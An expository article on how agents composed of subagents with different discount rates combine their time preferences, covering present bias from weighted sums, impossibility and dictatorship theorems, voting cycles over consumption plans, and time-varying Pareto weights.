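# Subagents with different discount rates: time inconsistency and the conflict between investing and consuming

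## Discounting, subagents and the choice between investing and consuming

In economics and decision theory, time preference is the weight an agent gives to later benefits compared with the same benefits now. Most models give an agent a single time preference, but a composite agent's choices result from combining the preferences of several subagents, each with its own utility function and time preference. The subagents may be people. *Collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2015) mentions families deciding how much to save, partners splitting a firm's profits between payouts and investment, and countries with a sovereign wealth fund to spend. Subagents may also be parts of one person. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) counts "different motives within one individual" among the groups it studies.

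Subagents with different discount rates will disagree about investment, because investing means giving something up now to get more later. This raises the questions of whether an agent made up of such subagents must be time-inconsistent, making plans and then dropping them, and whether its most patient subagents, which save when the others would spend, end up controlling its resources.

### Discounting

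The standard model puts patience into one number. A subagent's discount factor, β, is the value today of one unit of utility that arrives a period from now. With β = 0.95, a unit of utility next period counts for 0.95 today, a unit two periods off for 0.95², or about 0.90, and so on. Weighting utility t periods ahead by β to the power t, with one constant β, is exponential discounting. A stream of consumption then has the value

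$$U=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^{t}\,u(c_t)$$

where c_t is consumption in period t and the function u turns consumption into utility. A higher β means more patience. Some authors use the discount rate instead, the rate at which future utility loses value, which equals −ln β per period.

The running example has a patient subagent with β = 0.95, a discount rate of about 5.1% a period, and an impatient one with β = 0.80, a rate of about 22.3%. If a period is a year, that gap is modest compared with the range measured in people. Millner and Heal cite a survey of experiments and field studies with estimates from minus 6% a year to infinity.

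### A stock that grows by a tenth each period

Suppose the composite agent owns a stock S of something useful. Each period it consumes an amount c, and whatever remains grows by a factor of 1.1:

$$S_{t+1}=1.1\,(S_t-c_t)$$

Utility is logarithmic, u(c) = ln c, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Economists call the version without growth the cake-eating problem. QuantEcon's open lecture *Optimal Savings I* describes it as choosing how much to enjoy today and how much to leave for the future.

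Let one subagent decide alone, and suppose it has found its best plan. It considers moving a tiny amount ε of consumption from this period to the next. The slope of ln c is 1/c, so the sacrifice costs ε/c_t. The amount grows to 1.1ε and yields 1.1ε/c_{t+1} next period, which counts for β times as much today. At the best plan the gain and the loss must balance, or the subagent would go on moving consumption:

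$$\frac{1}{c_t}=\frac{1.1\,\beta}{c_{t+1}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad c_{t+1}=1.1\,\beta\,c_t$$

This fixes how fast consumption changes but not where it starts. For the starting level, note that consuming c_t in period t uses up c_t/1.1^t of today's stock, because that is the amount which grows into c_t by then. Consumption in period t is (1.1β)^t times c_0, so the 1.1s cancel and the successive claims on today's stock are c_0, βc_0, β²c_0 and so on. They add up to c_0/(1 − β). The best plan wastes nothing, so this sum equals the whole stock:

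$$c_0=(1-\beta)\,S_0$$

The same reasoning applies in every later period, so a subagent acting alone always consumes the share 1 − β of the stock and leaves the share β to grow. This multiplies the stock by 1.1β each period.

| Starting from a stock of 100 | Patient (0.95) | Impatient (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Share consumed each period | 5% | 20% |
| Change in the stock per period | +4.5% | −12% |
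| Stock after ten periods | 155 | 28 |
| Consumption at the start | 5 | 20 |
| Consumption after ten periods | 7.8 | 5.6 |

The impatient subagent can foresee that the stock will dwindle, and its plan is not a mistake given its discount rate. The plan gives higher consumption than the patient plan for the first nine periods, which carry 87% of the impatient subagent's total weight across all periods, compared with 37% of the patient subagent's.

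With logarithmic utility, the return on the stock does not affect the share consumed. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes the future richer, which reduces the need to save, and the two effects cancel. The return does affect whether the stock grows. Here it grows under any subagent with β above 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Millner and Heal use the continuous-time version of this model, in which a lone agent consumes its discount rate times the stock. The ranking of the two subagents does not depend on logarithmic utility. For a stock that does not grow, QuantEcon's *Cake Eating* gives the best share as 1 − β^(1/γ), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value and γ = 1 is the logarithmic case. At γ = 2 the shares fall to 2.5% and 10.6%, and the impatient subagent still takes about four times as much.

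### Where the two agree, and where they do not

If the two subagents share whatever the stock provides, both accept free resources and object to waste, because a larger stock allows more consumption at some date without requiring less at any other.

But they would give up different amounts of current consumption to get it. Suppose the composite agent will consume a fixed share of the stock each period, starting next period. A stock 1% larger next period then means 1% more consumption in every period after this one. Those periods have a total weight of β/(1 − β), which is 19 for the patient subagent and 4 for the impatient one. To get the extra 1%, the patient subagent would give up as much as 17% of this period's consumption, and the impatient one about 4%. Both therefore want the larger stock only if getting it takes no more than about 4% of this period's consumption.

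The same disagreement arises over single projects, where the arithmetic is simpler. Suppose for now that each unit of benefit adds one unit of utility before discounting, whenever it arrives. If a project costs 1 now and pays X after ten periods, a subagent with discount factor β wants it when β¹⁰X exceeds 1. Since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.599 and 0.80¹⁰ about 0.107, the patient subagent accepts when X exceeds 1.67 and the impatient one only when X exceeds 9.31, so they disagree when X is between those thresholds. The gap widens with the delay. For a project that pays after thirty periods, the thresholds are 4.66 and 808, so the subagents will rarely agree on very long-term investments.

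One unit left in the stock for ten periods grows to 2.59, which is inside the disputed range. With linear utility, the patient subagent would therefore leave everything in the stock forever, while the impatient one would consume it all immediately. The economist Tjalling Koopmans called the patient subagent's predicament the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". With logarithmic utility, both subagents would consume some of the stock and leave the rest invested.

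A composite agent that acts only when its subagents are unanimous, and otherwise leaves things as they are, would pass up free resources. Suppose it is offered two deals. The first costs 1 unit now and pays 5 after ten periods, and the impatient subagent vetoes it. The second pays 1 now and costs 3 after ten periods, and the patient subagent vetoes it. Together, the deals would yield 2 units after ten periods at no net cost now, which both subagents want. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth once held that an agent with such gaps in its preferences need not lose by them. In *Why Not Subagents?* he withdraws the claim and accepts that such an agent can follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another it could have followed.

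### Adding the subagents together

Most of the theory therefore lets the composite agent trade one subagent's utility against another's by maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. Each subagent's weight in the sum is called its Pareto weight, λ. When all the weights are positive, the sum satisfies the Pareto condition, which means that if every subagent prefers one option to another, so does the composite agent. In the running example, both subagents start with a weight of one half, and the composite agent's threshold for the ten-period project is 2.83.

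The form of the sum depends on who consumes what. Under common consumption all subagents experience the same stream, as a couple do with the house they live in. The composite agent then maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left[\lambda\beta_1^{t}+(1-\lambda)\beta_2^{t}\right]u(c_t)$$

Under private consumption each subagent has its own stream, and the streams compete for one stock, as when the same couple pay for separate hobbies from a joint account:

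$$\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta_1^{t}\,u(c^1_t)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta_2^{t}\,u(c^2_t)$$

Whether consumption is private or shared matters a great deal to the impatient subagent. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, points out that a plan can reduce the subagent's private consumption towards zero but cannot exclude it from consumption that everyone shares. The distinction matters less for the size of the stock, at least with logarithmic utility. If a subagent receives a share s of total consumption C, its utility is ln(sC) = ln s + ln C. Millner and Heal use this to separate the choice of total consumption from the choice of who gets it, so the running example can serve for both cases.

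### Consistency, invariance and stationarity

When the choice is between 10 units of utility at one date and 12 units one period later, the patient subagent waits, because 0.95 × 12 = 11.4, which is more than 10. The impatient subagent takes the 10, because 0.80 × 12 = 9.6. Each subagent makes the same choice on any day and for any pair of adjacent dates, near or far. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) distinguishes three easily confused properties that this regularity combines.

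An agent is time-consistent if a plan it chooses today is still the one it prefers when the later dates arrive. For example, if it decides on date 0 to pass up the 10 on date 5 and wait for the 12, it still wants to wait when date 5 comes.

Time invariance means that an agent's preferences depend on how far away rewards are, not on the calendar date. If the agent chooses 10 now over 12 next period on date 0, it makes the same choice on date 5. Halevy borrows the phrase "stopwatch time" to describe how the agent measures every delay from the moment of choosing.

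Stationarity requires that an agent's ranking of two streams on a single decision date stay the same when both streams are delayed by the same amount. If on date 0 the agent prefers 12 on date 1 to 10 on date 0, then on date 0 it must also prefer 12 on date 6 to 10 on date 5.

Pakhnin constructs preferences that have one property and lack the other two, and his constructions carry over to the choice between 10 and 12:

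- Let an agent discount by 0.95 a period and also multiply everything after the present by 0.7. On date 0 it plans to wait on date 5, because the 0.7 applies to both rewards and cancels. When date 5 comes, waiting is worth only 0.7 × 0.95 × 12, or 7.98, and it takes the 10. It behaves like this on every date, so it is time-invariant, but it is neither time-consistent nor stationary. Discounting a delay more heavily when it begins now than when it begins later is present bias.
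- Let the extra 0.7 apply on date 0 alone. The agent grabs the 10 on date 0 and waits on every later date, just as it always meant to. It is time-consistent without being time-invariant or stationary.
- Let the patient subagent decide on even dates and the impatient one on odd dates. Each date's preferences are exponential and so stationary. But the plan that the patient subagent makes on date 0, to wait on date 5, falls to the impatient one to carry out, and it takes the 10. Consistency and invariance both fail.

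Halevy proved that any two of the properties imply the third. For example, time invariance and stationarity together imply time consistency. An agent on date 0 compares 10 on date 5 with 12 on date 6. By time invariance, the agent on date 5 ranks 10 on date 10 against 12 on date 11 in the same way, since the delays are the same. By stationarity, it keeps that ranking when both rewards come five periods earlier. So on date 5 it ranks 10 on date 5 against 12 on date 6 as it did on date 0, which is time consistency.

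Real people, too, can be time-consistent without having stationary preferences, or the reverse. Halevy asked students at the University of British Columbia to choose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later, first with the earlier payment due at once and then with it due in four weeks. Four weeks later, he asked them to make the second choice again. More than half were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices, and about half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences. Present bias at a single date is therefore a poor guide to who will abandon a plan. The sums were small and the delays short, so the proportions may not hold in other settings.

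People also disagree about which property is worth keeping. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency and none in stationarity, whereas Millner and Heal consider the appeal of stationarity part of the case for exponential discounting. A single exponential subagent doesn't have to choose, because it is stationary, time-consistent and time-invariant. A composite agent with positive weights on discount factors of 0.95 and 0.80 cannot have all three properties. An average of 0.95^t and 0.80^t is not the t-th power of any one number, so the agent is not stationary, and by Halevy's result it cannot be both time-consistent and time-invariant. Jackson and Yariv's theorem that such an agent must be time-inconsistent assumes time invariance, as Millner and Heal (2018) observe.

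### What it would mean for the patient to dominate

The question of who prevails needs the same care, because "dominance of the patient" can refer to a weight, to ownership or to control.

Dominance in weight concerns the composite agent's objective. With equal initial weights, utility ten periods ahead enters the date-0 objective with a weight of 0.5 × 0.599 for the patient subagent and 0.5 × 0.107 for the impatient one. The patient subagent thus has 85% of the total weight, and its share approaches 100% for more distant periods. These shares describe the plan made at date 0. If the composite agent returns to equal weights at every new date, the patient subagent's 85% share always applies to utility ten periods ahead, while the two subagents always have equal weight on current utility.

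Ownership concerns the stock itself and makes sense only if subagents hold separate claims on it. Frank Ramsey's 1928 conjecture that the most patient end up with all the capital is about ownership.

Control concerns whose discount factor sets policy, and it need not follow either of the others. Pakhnin reviews voting procedures in which the voter with the median discount factor decides, so the most patient member of a group of three with different discount factors never sets policy.

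Whether the composite agent is time-consistent also doesn't determine which subagent prevails. If the impatient subagent has sole control, the composite agent is time-consistent but runs its stock down by 12% each period.

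## Theorems on combining unequal discount factors

Economists ran into the difficulty in the 1960s, while looking for a discount rate for public investment. Feldstein (1964), in *The Social Time Preference Discount Rate in Cost Benefit Analysis*, gives the example of nuclear and conventional power. A nuclear station costs more to build than a conventional one but less to run, so the choice depends on how heavily the government discounts later savings. If its citizens discount at different rates, the government needs a single rate to represent them all. Jackson and Yariv recount that Stephen Marglin in 1963 and Feldstein a year later found it hard to derive one that stays constant over time.

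The running example shows why. With equal weights on discount factors of 0.95 and 0.80, the composite agent values a unit of utility at 0.875 if it arrives next period, 0.353 in ten periods and 0.108 in thirty. A single exponential agent would need discount rates of 13.4%, 10.4% and 7.4% a period, respectively, to reproduce those values. A government would undervalue savings thirty years away if it used 13.4% throughout, and overvalue next year's savings if it used 7.4%.

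### Constantine and Patience

Jackson and Yariv illustrate how this affects choices using a couple who share everything they consume. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8, and they decide by adding up their utilities. Suppose they must choose between 10 units of utility each today and 15 each tomorrow. Today's option is worth 10 + 10 = 20 and tomorrow's is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they choose today's.

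If both options are delayed by a day, the 10 units are worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the 15 units are worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so the couple prefer to wait. They make the same choice at any longer delay. Yet neither would ever switch if they decided alone. Constantine always takes the 10, because 15 a day later is worth only 7.5 to him, and Patience always waits, because it is worth 12 to her.

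The couple make both comparisons today, so they have not yet abandoned a plan. Whether they do so tomorrow depends on how they add up their utilities then. If they weight them equally again, taking the 10 gives a total of 20 and waiting gives 19.5, so they take the 10 and reverse their plan. If they instead weight Constantine's utility by 0.5 and Patience's by 0.8, as today's plan did for tomorrow, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they wait as planned. Their lack of stationarity leads to a reversal only if they are also time-invariant, and the same condition applies to the theorems below.

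### Why a weighted sum is present-biased

The couple's switch is an instance of a general result. Write D(t) for the weight that the composite agent gives today to utility t periods ahead:

$$D(t)=\lambda\beta_1^{t}+(1-\lambda)\beta_2^{t}$$

The ratio D(t+1)/D(t) is the one-period factor at date t. Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, use it to measure how impatient an agent is between two adjacent dates. If the factor is 0.9, the agent is indifferent between 9 units of utility at the earlier date and 10 at the later one. For an exponential agent the factor is simply β. For the composite agent it is a mean of the two discount factors:

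$$\frac{D(t+1)}{D(t)}=w_t\,\beta_1+(1-w_t)\,\beta_2,\qquad w_t=\frac{\lambda\beta_1^{t}}{\lambda\beta_1^{t}+(1-\lambda)\beta_2^{t}}$$

Here w_t is the patient subagent's share of the total weight on date t. The impatient subagent's weight shrinks faster than the patient subagent's, so w_t rises with t and the mean moves towards the higher discount factor.

| Periods ahead | Patient subagent's share of the weight | One-period factor |
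|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.875 |
| 5 | 70% | 0.905 |
| 10 | 85% | 0.927 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.945 |
| 30 | 99% | 0.949 |

The argument works for any number of subagents. Let E and Var be the mean and variance of the discount factors when each subagent counts in proportion to its share of the weight at date t. The one-period factor at date t is E[β]. Multiplying each share by that subagent's own β gives the weights for the next date, so the next factor is E[β²]/E[β], and the increase is

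$$\frac{E[\beta^2]}{E[\beta]}-E[\beta]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\beta]}{E[\beta]}$$

The variance is positive whenever two subagents with different discount factors both have positive weight, so the one-period factor rises at every date. In the running example, the variance at date 0 is 0.075², or 0.0056, and the factor rises from 0.875 to 0.881.

The composite agent is therefore present-biased. It waits when the earlier reward divided by the later one is below the one-period discount factor. Because this factor only rises as the rewards move further into the future, an agent that would wait now would also wait if both rewards were postponed. If the ratio lies between the factor now and the factor at a later date, the agent takes the earlier reward now but waits if both rewards are postponed to that date. For example, 10/11 is about 0.909, so the composite agent takes 10 units now over 11 next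 period but waits for the 11 if the choice is six or more periods away. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) presents this result along with a laboratory experiment.

The pattern of the bias depends on the mix of subagents. If their discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of β^t is 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic discount function that psychologists and economists often fit to individual behaviour. The one-period factor is then 1/2 at date 0, 2/3 at date 1 and 3/4 at date 2. A mix of two subagents can produce the other common form, quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If a subagent with β = 0.95 has a weight of 0.7 and one that cares only about the present has a weight of 0.3, utility now has a total weight of 1 and utility t periods ahead has a weight of 0.7 × 0.95^t. A single agent that discounts by 0.95 per period and multiplies all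 future utility by a further 0.7 has the same preferences.

Jackson and Yariv warn that a researcher who fits one discount function to a mixed population is in effect averaging its members, and will find present bias even if none of them has any. They also suggest that people may be present-biased because they combine motives with different discount factors. The theorem makes this possible, but present bias alone is weak evidence for it, because combining exponential discounters can produce so many different patterns. Chambers and colleagues prove that nearly any discount function with a rising one-period factor could come from exponential discounters who trade in a market instead of adding up their utilities. Each has an income to spend on consumption at different dates. The impatient buy consumption at early dates and the patient buy it at late ones, so prices fall more slowly the later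 the date.

The effect persists when the subagents are themselves present-biased. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016), in *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience*, consider subagents whose impatience may decline with delay and who can be ranked by how strongly it declines. They prove that a weighted average of different discount functions has impatience that declines more strongly than that of the subagent whose impatience declines least. Exponential subagents all have constant impatience, so Jackson and Yariv's result is a special case.

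But their paper also shows that the most patient subagent's dominance in the distant future depends on exponential discounting. Suppose each subagent weights utility t periods ahead by 1/(1 + ht), where h is its hyperbolic discount rate. Anchugina and colleagues find that the combined rate for the distant future is the weighted harmonic mean of the subagents' rates, not the lowest rate. They state the result for one decision maker who is unsure of its discount rate, with probabilities as the weights, but the algebra is the same for multiple subagents. With rates of 0.05 and 0.25 and equal weights, the harmonic mean is 0.083. The patient subagent's share of the weight levels off at five-sixths, whereas with exponential discounting it would approach 100%.

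### Why only a dictatorial rule is consistent

A theorem that Jackson and Yariv published in 2015 shows that a wide class of alternatives to the weighted sum would not avoid the problem either. In the theorem, all members of a group experience the same stream of consumption. Each discounts exponentially and has a smooth utility function that increases with consumption, and these functions may differ. A collective utility function uses the members' preferences to assign a number to every stream, and the group chooses the stream with the highest number. The collective function must be smooth and satisfy the Pareto condition, but it need not be a weighted sum.

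Jackson and Yariv use "time consistency" for a condition on this single ranking of streams. Putting the same first period in front of two streams must not change which ranks higher, a requirement called stationarity. Nor must the ranking change when both streams are changed in the same way in a period where they are identical. Jackson and Yariv acknowledge that other economists use "time consistency" to mean keeping to plans, and say that the two ideas are similar when an agent evaluates streams in the same way in each period.

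By the theorem, a group that meets these conditions must have the same discount factor as one of its members. If no two members share a discount factor, the group must also have that member's utility function, so it ranks every stream as that member does.

The proof begins with Koopmans's 1960 result that a continuous ranking with these properties must be exponential, with a single discount factor δ. The Pareto condition rules out a δ above every member's discount factor, because the group would sometimes postpone consumption when all its members wanted it sooner. It also rules out a δ below all of them, because the group would sometimes consume sooner when all its members preferred to wait.

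An intermediate value is harder to rule out. Suppose the composite agent in the running example discounts exponentially at 0.875, the average of 0.95 and 0.80. Offer it a swap over three dates, measured in small units of utility: 1,000 more now, 2,290 fewer next period and 1,310 more in the period after that. The swap is worth

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{patient:}\quad & 1000-0.95\times 2290+0.95^2\times 1310\approx +6.8\\
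\text{impatient:}\quad & 1000-0.80\times 2290+0.80^2\times 1310\approx +6.4\\
\text{composite:}\quad & 1000-0.875\times 2290+0.875^2\times 1310\approx -0.8
\end{aligned}$$

Both subagents want the swap but the composite agent refuses it, which violates the Pareto condition. The impatient subagent accepts the loss in the middle for the extra utility now, and the patient one accepts it for the extra utility at the end.

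The same kind of swap works against any δ that no member shares. Add 1 unit now, subtract 2/δ next period and add 1/δ² in the period after. To a member with discount factor β, this is worth

$$1-\frac{2\beta}{\delta}+\frac{\beta^2}{\delta^2}=\left(1-\frac{\beta}{\delta}\right)^2$$

A member's gain is a square, which is positive unless β = δ. If no member's β equals δ, every member gains, while the group, which discounts at δ, is indifferent. If the first payment is then reduced by a small enough amount, every member still gains but the group loses. The group can avoid this conflict only if δ equals some member's β, because that member then loses too. A similar swap shows that the group must also share that member's utility function.

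An agent that maximizes a weighted sum accepts the swap because it values utility two periods ahead at 0.771, the average of 0.95² and 0.80². An exponential agent with δ = 0.875 values it at 0.875², or 0.766. That small difference is the start of the present bias, and removing it makes the composite agent reject a change that both subagents want.

The conflict arises only when members have different discount factors and the options are sufficiently varied. With two dates, the group can use the average discount factor without violating the Pareto condition, because the swap needs a third date. The average also works if each option is a single reward at a single date. If members differ in taste but have the same discount factor, the group can average their utility functions and discount the result at that factor, which takes everyone into account and is still consistent.

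Jackson and Yariv call a rule dictatorial if the group's ranking matches one member's for a given set of preferences. That member may change when the preferences do, whereas in most of social choice theory a dictator is a person whose preferences prevail whatever the others want. Pakhnin calls Jackson and Yariv's version *ex post* dictatorship. A group that always adopts its members' median discount factor is dictatorial in this sense, although no member has any special power. The member whose ranking the group matches need not be the patient one.

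Jackson and Yariv show that it helps little to give up stationarity and let the composite agent discount each date arbitrarily. Suppose all members share one utility function, which has an unlimited range, and the group maximises a sum of that utility over time with an arbitrary weight on each date. If those weights are not a mix of the members' own discount functions, there are two streams that all the members rank one way and the group ranks the other. The Pareto condition therefore requires the group to maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities, which makes it either dictatorial or present-biased. It cannot be future-biased, and it can be present-biased for some delays and exponential for others only if a member with β = 0 is allowed, as in the mix above.

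### When each subagent has its own consumption

Under private consumption, the subagents can disagree even about immediate consumption. Suppose the composite agent weights both subagents equally and can give either 11 units of utility to the impatient subagent, whose discount factor is 0.80, or 10 units to the patient one, whose discount factor is 0.95. If either option would be delivered now, it chooses the 11 units for the impatient subagent. If either would be delivered next period, the 11 units are worth 0.80 × 11 = 8.8 and the 10 units are worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so it chooses the patient subagent. Delaying both options equally reverses their ranking, so the composite agent's preferences are not stationary.

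Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, studies the general version of this case, in which each person has their own arbitrary stream. He finds that a social ranking which satisfies the Pareto condition can be time-consistent and independent of the past only if each person's utility adds up over time and the ranking is a weighted sum of those utilities. These conditions allow unequal discount rates, but for the ranking to be stationary as well, everyone must have the same constant rate.

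Streams that are identical for everyone are a special case of separate streams. Jackson and Yariv point out that a version of Zuber's result therefore follows from theirs, but not the reverse. They also extend their theorem to consumption that is partly private, so it still applies to a couple who keep some of their spending separate.

The dictatorial solution is worse here than under common consumption for the subagent given no weight, because that subagent gets nothing from the start.

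### Voting on plans

Subagents could try to get round these theorems by voting, which lets them compare plans two at a time without a collective utility function. But if they vote on whole plans, the plan that suits the median discount factor loses to some alternative. By contrast, when voters differ in one trait and choose a single number, such as a tax rate, the median voter's favourite often beats every alternative.

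If a third subagent with a discount factor of 0.875 joins the running example and the three vote on the three-date swap, the swap wins by two votes to one because the patient and impatient subagents both gain. A second proposal brings consumption forward by providing 87 more units of utility now and 100 fewer next period. The table shows what each change is worth compared with the original plan.

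| Change to the original plan | Patient (0.95) | Median (0.875) | Impatient (0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap: +1,000, then −2,290, then +1,310 | +6.8 | −0.8 | +6.4 |
| Bring forward: +87, then −100 | −8.0 | −0.5 | +7.0 |

The patient and impatient subagents vote for the swap over the original plan, so the swap wins. Bringing consumption forward beats the swap, because the impatient subagent prefers 7.0 to 6.4 and the median one prefers a loss of 0.5 to a loss of 0.8. But the patient and median subagents vote for the original plan over bringing consumption forward. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, and any of the three plans can win, depending on the order of the votes. Whoever sets that order controls the outcome, and this need not be the most patient subagent or the median one.

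Pakhnin proves that even the median subagent's favourite plan loses in this way. In his example, three subagents with logarithmic utility divide a stock that does not grow over three dates. If the stock is 100 and the median discount factor is 0.875, the median's favourite plan is to consume 37.9, then 33.1, then 29.0. Moving a small amount from the middle date, half to the first and half to the last, gives each subagent a gain roughly proportional to (1 − β/0.875)², the same square as before. The other two subagents both gain, while the median's gain is zero to a first approximation and slightly negative after accounting for the diminishing value of extra consumption. Any other plan also loses, because the median subagent and one of the others would both gain from some move between two dates.

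The theorem guarantees that a majority for change exists, but with discount factors this close together, that majority has little to gain. A change of this shape helps both outer subagents only if it takes less than about 0.15 units from the middle date, and at best it is worth less than 0.001% of the first date's consumption to either of them. A small cost of holding another vote would be enough to keep the median's plan in place.

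In *Voting over economic plans*, Boylan and McKelvey (1995) prove the result for a growing economy. If voters can commit to consumption for at least three periods ahead, then for any feasible plan there is a modified plan that a majority prefers. In *Political Competition in a Model of Economic Growth*, Boylan, Ledyard and McKelvey (1996) show that requiring a larger majority does little to prevent this. When all discount factors differ, any plan that is optimal for some discount factor loses to another plan that all voters, or all but one, prefer. The two plans need to differ in only three consecutive periods. The exception follows from the square, since a small swap benefits every voter except one whose own discount factor the plan already fits.

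Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting produces cycles whenever there are at least three voters and no majority shares a discount factor, unless the choice of streams is severely restricted. They extend this result to weighted votes and supermajority rules. Such voting is stationary, because delaying two streams equally doesn't change how any voter ranks them. But the resulting collective ranking is not transitive, so there may be no best plan to follow consistently over time. Boylan and McKelvey also consider choosing the plan that would lose by the smallest possible majority, and find that this produces a political business cycle.

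Both of these voting papers find that the cycles disappear when voters cannot commit to later periods. Boylan and colleagues model two candidates who can promise consumption only for the current period. The voters then get the median voter's optimal plan, which would lose if they could vote on whole consumption streams. The group is acting on one member's discount factor, which makes the outcome dictatorial in Jackson and Yariv's sense, so its consistency does not contradict their theorem.

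## Ways to restore consistency and what each costs

The impossibility theorem assumes a composite agent that gives its subagents the same weights every time it decides. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, show that if the weights can change, the agent can take account of every subagent and still keep to its plans, but the weights have to shift towards the patient subagent every period. Other economists have kept the weights fixed and instead changed how well the agent foresees its own behaviour, which unanimous wishes it must respect, or what its subagents may vote on.

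### Weights that change over time

Constantine and Patience, the couple in the previous section, abandoned their plan if they went back to equal weights the next day, but kept it if they weighted their utilities by their discount factors. The same applies to the running example. Going back to equal weights on date 1 divides the patient subagent's planned weight by 0.95 and the impatient one's by 0.80, which shifts relative weight toward the impatient one.

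To cancel the effect, the composite agent can multiply each subagent's weight by that subagent's discount factor every period. The date-1 objective is then the date-0 objective with its first period removed. Rescaled so that the weights add up to one, the patient subagent's weight on date τ is

$$\lambda_\tau=\frac{\lambda_0\,\beta_1^{\tau}}{\lambda_0\,\beta_1^{\tau}+(1-\lambda_0)\,\beta_2^{\tau}}$$

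Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum is time-consistent only if its weights follow this rule, and time-invariant only if they never change. (Anyone who looks up the formulas in Pakhnin's review should know that its section 3.2, on common consumption, swaps the labels "TC" and "TI". The text around them is correct.)

The drawback is that the impatient subagent steadily loses influence. Starting from equal weights, the patient subagent's weight after one period is 0.475 and the impatient one's is 0.400, or 54% and 46% after rescaling. The patient subagent has 85% after ten periods and 97% after twenty. Different starting weights change only how long this takes, because the ratio of the patient subagent's weight to the impatient one's rises by a factor of 0.95/0.80 each period, doubling about every four periods. A patient subagent that starts with a weight of 1% has the majority by date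 27.

In the date-0 plan, the same percentages were weights on utility at distant dates. Under the updating rule, the composite agent also uses them to make its decisions when those dates arrive, so a subagent that dominates the distant part of the plan eventually controls policy.

Whether this is unfair to the impatient subagent depends on how one measures a subagent's welfare. Suppose welfare on date 10 means lifetime utility, counted from date 0 and discounted to date 0. Nothing can change the first ten periods, and the rest of lifetime utility carries a factor of 0.95¹⁰ for the patient subagent and 0.80¹⁰ for the impatient one. A composite agent that puts constant, equal weights on lifetime utility will therefore split its weight on future utility 85 to 15 in favour of the patient subagent. Millner and Heal show that constant weights on lifetime utility and the corresponding shifting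 weights on future utility always produce the same choices. Conversely, fixed weights on future utility are equivalent to weights on lifetime utility that grow in favour of the impatient subagent. Each rule looks even-handed under only one measure of welfare, and the subagents' own choices can't be used to tell which measure is right, since an exponential subagent behaves identically under both.

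Millner and Heal therefore argue from cases. Twin sisters, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, inherit a fortune, and a planner gives them half each. If they have the running example's discount factors and the fortune is 100, ten periods later Ada has 14 left and Bertha has 78. A time-invariant planner who returns at this point sees that the sisters have equal claims but unequal holdings, and moves 32 from Bertha to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair to Bertha and to want a planner who remembers how much each sister has already spent.

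Their second case is a country that finds oil. Each generation decides how much to extract, and its members disagree about how much the future matters. Later generations took no part in the first decision, so Millner and Heal find it more realistic that each generation will weigh its own members' opinions afresh. They are describing what would happen and do not claim that it would be right.

A composite agent whose subagents persist seems more like the twins. But the argument from the twins depends on Ada's past enjoyment of her spending still counting ten years later. If a subagent is more like a motive concerned only with the future, its earlier satisfaction gives it no reason to accept less influence now, and the oil case is a better comparison.

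The updating rule also needs a starting date. Two composite agents with the same subagents, the same stock of 100 and equal starting weights will consume different amounts now if they formed at different times. One formed today consumes 8, while one formed ten periods ago consumes 5.6. For the twins, the obvious starting date is the day of the inheritance, but for many composite agents any choice would be arbitrary.

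The agent also has to remember how long ago it started. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) gives an example with two principals, Alice and Bob, who receive the same rewards from one agent but have discount factors of 2/3 and 1/3. The agent chooses how many steps to wait in an initial state before moving on. Neither principal's favourite strategy maximises the sum of their utilities, and the strategy that does requires memory. Under the updating rule, with equal initial weights, Alice's share of the weight is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one step and 4/5 after two, so the best action in a given state can depend on how much time has passed.

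### Why a group might choose such weights

Millner and Heal show that the updating rule works but don't explain why a group would adopt it. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, derives the rule from efficient saving under private consumption. The members of a group pool their capital, and each period they decide how much to consume and how to divide it, leaving the rest invested. They also decide how much utility each member can expect from the next period onwards, within what the remaining capital can provide.

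A unit of utility promised to a member for next period is worth λβ to the group today, where λ is the member's current weight and β is the member's discount factor. An efficient group therefore promises more to members with a high λβ. The updating rule makes next period's weights proportional to λβ, and a planner using those weights would choose exactly what the group promised. In this sense, next period's weights record the group's promises. Alcalá proves that the resulting collective preferences are time-consistent but neither stationary nor time-invariant.

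In the model, each member's share of consumption equals its weight if utility is logarithmic, so the patient member of the running example consumes 85% of the total on date 10. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with γ = 2, shares are proportional to the square roots of the weights and the patient member consumes 70%. The impatient member's share still tends to zero over time, or to a subsistence level if the utility function includes one.

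Alcalá's derivation explains why members would want such promises on date 0, but not how the promises would be enforced. By date 10 the impatient member would do better under a new agreement with equal weights, and nothing in the model stops it from demanding one. The updating rule therefore describes a group that can bind itself, or whose members honour old bargains voluntarily.

### A binding plan and a replanned path

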